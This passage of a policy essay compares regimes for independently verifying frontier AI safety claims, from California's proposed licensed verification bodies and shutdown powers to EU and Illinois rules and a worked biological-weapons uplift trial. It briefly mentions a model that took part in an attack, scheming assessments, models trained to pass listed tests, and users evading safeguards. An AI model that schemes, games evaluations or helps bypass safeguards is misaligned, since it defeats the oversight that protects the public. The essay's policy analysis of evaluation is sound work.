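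Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, so a developer can't opt out. But a yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models. A developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits, and an auditor who studied only the latest would miss the other five. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits cover the whole organisation as well as single systems, which would let an auditor check how the developer made its decisions about all six.

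The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for these risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 working days.

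A developer that finds no evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule sensibly counts missing evidence against the developer. But the developer also sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, so lenient criteria could let it accept a risk despite a lot of uncertainty. The main check on this is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which receives the developer's report without redactions except those that national security laws require. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

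### What California's report would change

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November 2026, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise.

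SB 813 lets developers choose whether to use an IVO, but under the report's proposal a large developer could not operate lawfully without one.

In its September order, California had asked the agency to consider verification under standards that an IVO judged adequate. The report instead gives the state the job of setting baseline standards. This is an improvement because an IVO that wants clients has a reason to judge an easy standard adequate.

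The report is less decisive about who should choose and pay the IVO. It recommends that California consider having officials assign the work, but leaves the decision to the legislature. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, finds this encouraging. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise selected by the governor's office, so it doesn't represent critics' views. Leaving the choice of laboratory open seems more worrying than Bullock suggests, because a developer that could choose among licensed IVOs could still look for the most lenient.

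One recommendation is for the state to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. This could give developers one more reason to prefer a quick check over an investigation, because a 10% surcharge would add $10,000 to a $100,000 check and $500,000 to a $5 million investigation. A flat charge on each large developer could raise the same money without this effect.

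The report treats shutdowns differently and puts the burden of proof on the state. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. Placing the burden on the state makes sense because a sudden shutdown could hurt hospitals and businesses that already depend on the model.

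The developer would have the first duty to contain a dangerous model, and independent bodies would regularly test whether its shutdown procedures worked. According to Al Bayan's *California Moves to Seize the AI Off Switch from Companies*, the report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are difficult to disable. The shutdown power is therefore a poor substitute for evidence gathered before release.

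None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification and shutdown authority.

### Four designs and the reasons for them

Lawmakers can choose among several designs, which differ mainly in whose expertise they rely on.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but leave people exposed to the risks if they wait. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. The state learns about the risks without having to know the right rules in advance.

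This is a good start, but the state can verify a claim only if it has enough staff and access. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, cites the warning in California's 2025 expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding, as tobacco companies did. Ziosi and her co-authors agree that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment and describe SB 53 as a first step.

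Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised on California's November report, has long favoured licensed private regulators. In 2019 she applied the idea to AI with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private firms to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would revoke the licence of any firm that failed to achieve the outcomes. It would therefore need to understand results, but not every detail of a fast-changing technology.

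The design works best when results are easy to count. A government could set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and see within a year or two which private regulator's clients exceeded it. It can't do this for engineered pandemics, because a lenient regulator and a strict one would probably both record zero pandemics until one happened. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods or by whether they catch planted faults, which requires much of the expertise that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

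Public bodies can also test models directly, as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI do. They don't need the developer's fees, and they can handle classified information about weapons. Their main weakness is access, which a developer can often refuse or grant too late. The UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example. A legal right of access like the European Commission's would fix this, but public bodies would still need to find the staff. They also answer to politicians, who may want a national champion to succeed.

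The four assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues address the separate question of how much weight a verdict should carry, whoever gives it. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

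A regulator could write the levels into law. It might accept the lowest level for a claim that a model rarely gives bad medical advice, and require the next level up for a claim about biological weapons.

California's report combines state standards with private verification. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, praised this combination. The approach makes sense for most risks, since a legislature, unlike a laboratory, can decide how much risk is acceptable. For biological and chemical weapons, a public body should probably also do the testing, or at least repeat part of it, because few private laboratories should hold the most hazardous material.

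### Capture, box-ticking, scarce expertise and fragmented rules

Critics of outside verification worry about capture, in which developers come to control the people who are supposed to check them. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that create them. The Next Web reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR ran the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

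The free credits don't show that METR softened anything, and its findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. But an investigation on this scale would have been hard to afford without the company's help. A public fund could pay for the credits. Using a related model is a separate problem, because it might miss behaviour that it shares or rate that behaviour as acceptable. An evaluator could reduce this risk by having people, or another developer's model, reread a random sample of the records.

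Assigning laboratories and making licences revocable would weaken developers' influence over evaluators, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that such changes can work. But they would also shift some of the risk of capture to the state, because companies would lobby the officials who assign the work. People also move between these jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another the California Office of Emergency Services, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but licensing officials should face rules on past and future employers at least as strict as those AB 1405 sets for auditors.

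Even an independent laboratory can do little more than tick boxes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), California's report is meant to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately instead of performing "regulatory theater". This is hard to achieve with a longer checklist. If the rules list 40 tests, a developer can train its model to pass those 40, and the laboratory can defend itself by showing that it ran them.

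Having no checklist would be worse, however. The PIP case showed how much can go wrong when nobody has to do an obvious check such as comparing invoices with products. A standard should therefore require a few checks and reserve perhaps a third of the assessment time for tests that the laboratory chooses and does not announce. Planted faults would also expose a laboratory that only follows the list.

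The most practical objection to compulsory assessment is that too few people have the expertise to do it. Apollo's work at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. If ten developers each needed two such assessments a year, 40 specialists would have to work full time on scheming alone. Biological risk, hacking and automated AI research would each need different specialists. If a law required all these assessments at once, people with little experience would probably end up doing them in a hurry.

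Legislators can phase in the duties, starting with the largest risks. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and a legal duty gives them a reason to hire, which voluntary schemes don't. AVERI wants IVOs to prioritize steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. But during the phase-in, models may improve faster than the supply of evaluators grows. If so, a scheme that puts the burden of proof on developers would hold back more models, while a disclosure scheme would let more through unchecked.

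Developers also complain about fragmented rules. A company that sells in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union may have to report the same incident on several different schedules and pay for overlapping assessments. Governments could partly solve this by sharing test results while reaching their own verdicts. Accreditation bodies already accept one another's test reports, and two governments could rely on the same experiment even if they set different limits or placed the burden of proof on different parties. California's report would have the state refer to national and international standards, which would also help.

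Congress could set one rule for the whole country, but the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and has not replaced any state law. Whether a federal law would be better than the current mix of rules depends on what it requires. A law that replaced the state laws and required only disclosure would be simpler for developers, but it would also end Illinois's annual audits before anyone had seen their findings. For now, having different laws at least lets governments learn from one another's mistakes.

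### A biological-weapons claim under two schemes

A developer might claim that its new model gives no meaningful help with making a biological weapon, but nobody can test this claim until someone defines "meaningful help". A laboratory could ask novices to carry out harmless procedures that resemble steps in making a weapon. Half of them would have access to only the internet, and the other half to both the internet and the model. "Meaningful help" could then mean that the model raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

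The laboratory recruits 100 people for each group. With the internet alone, 20 succeed, and with the model 26 do, an increase of 6 points. Allowing a 5% chance of error in each direction, the margin around that figure is:

1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.26 × 0.74/100) = 0.098, or 9.8 points

The true increase could therefore be anywhere from about −4 to 16 points, so the model may give no help or considerably more than the limit allows.

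Under a disclosure scheme like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the developer decides what counts as meaningful help and chooses the laboratory. It then reports that the trial found no statistically significant increase. This is true, but it could mislead readers into thinking the trial had ruled out a dangerous increase. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer would have a fair chance of qualifying for that exemption. The developer also leaves the tasks out of its report because they might help somebody build a weapon, so outside biologists can't judge how closely the tasks resemble the actual work of building one.

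The state would have to prove that the developer broke the law, and a 6-point increase with that margin proves very little, so the model would go on sale. The developer would have no obligation to add stricter safeguards, though a cautious one might. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Under a licensed scheme built on California's report, the state sets the 10-point limit. An IVO designs the trial, and state biologists with the right clearance read the full results, including the tasks. If the legislature gives the developer the burden of proof, the developer has to show that the increase is below 10 points. The same 6-point result doesn't show this, so the IVO can't verify the claim. The law would then need a rule for this case, such as requiring the developer to withhold the model, limit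 it to vetted biologists or pay for a larger trial.

Both schemes can easily lead to the wrong decision with a trial of this size. The table shows how often this happens if 20% of novices succeed without the model and the party with the burden of proof has to keep its chance of error at 5%.

| People in each group | Harmless model that the IVO can't verify (false fail) | Model that adds 20 points but the state can't prove it (false pass) |
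|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 53% |
| 400 | 3% | 7% |

With 100 people in each group, a licensed scheme would therefore hold back almost half of the models that give no help, but it would almost never verify a model that adds 20 points, which is twice the permitted help. A disclosure scheme would let through slightly more than half of the models that add 20 points, but the state would almost never prove a violation against a model that gives no help.

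A trial four times as large would remove most of the errors under either scheme, but the developer has more reason to pay for it under the licensed scheme, because its model can't go on general sale without it. Under the disclosure scheme, the developer can already sell its model, and the state may lack both the money and the access to run the larger trial. The approval threshold is another reason to place the burden on the developer, since a biological attack would be much worse than a few months' delay.

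The licensed scheme can still produce a false pass if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the model adds only 2 points for novices who type ordinary questions, but 20 points for someone who knows how to get around its safeguards. A trial with 400 ordinary novices in each group would verify this model about 87% of the time. The model might also be useless to novices but very useful to a graduate student with two years in a laboratory. Enrolling more ordinary novices would not help in either case. The IVO would have to recruit other people and teach some of them to evade the safeguards, and it would need permission to do so even if the state's standard mentioned only novices.

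Suppose the IVO discovers after the release that skilled users get more help, but its new trial is small and again undecided. The emergency power would probably not apply, because an undecided result is not compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The state would need a milder power, such as ordering the developer to strengthen the safeguards or restrict biological questions until the IVO had finished a larger trial. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, reads the report as recommending authority to require such corrective action. The order would work only while the developer controlled access to the model. If the developer had made the model downloadable, the people most interested in a weapon could keep using the old copy.
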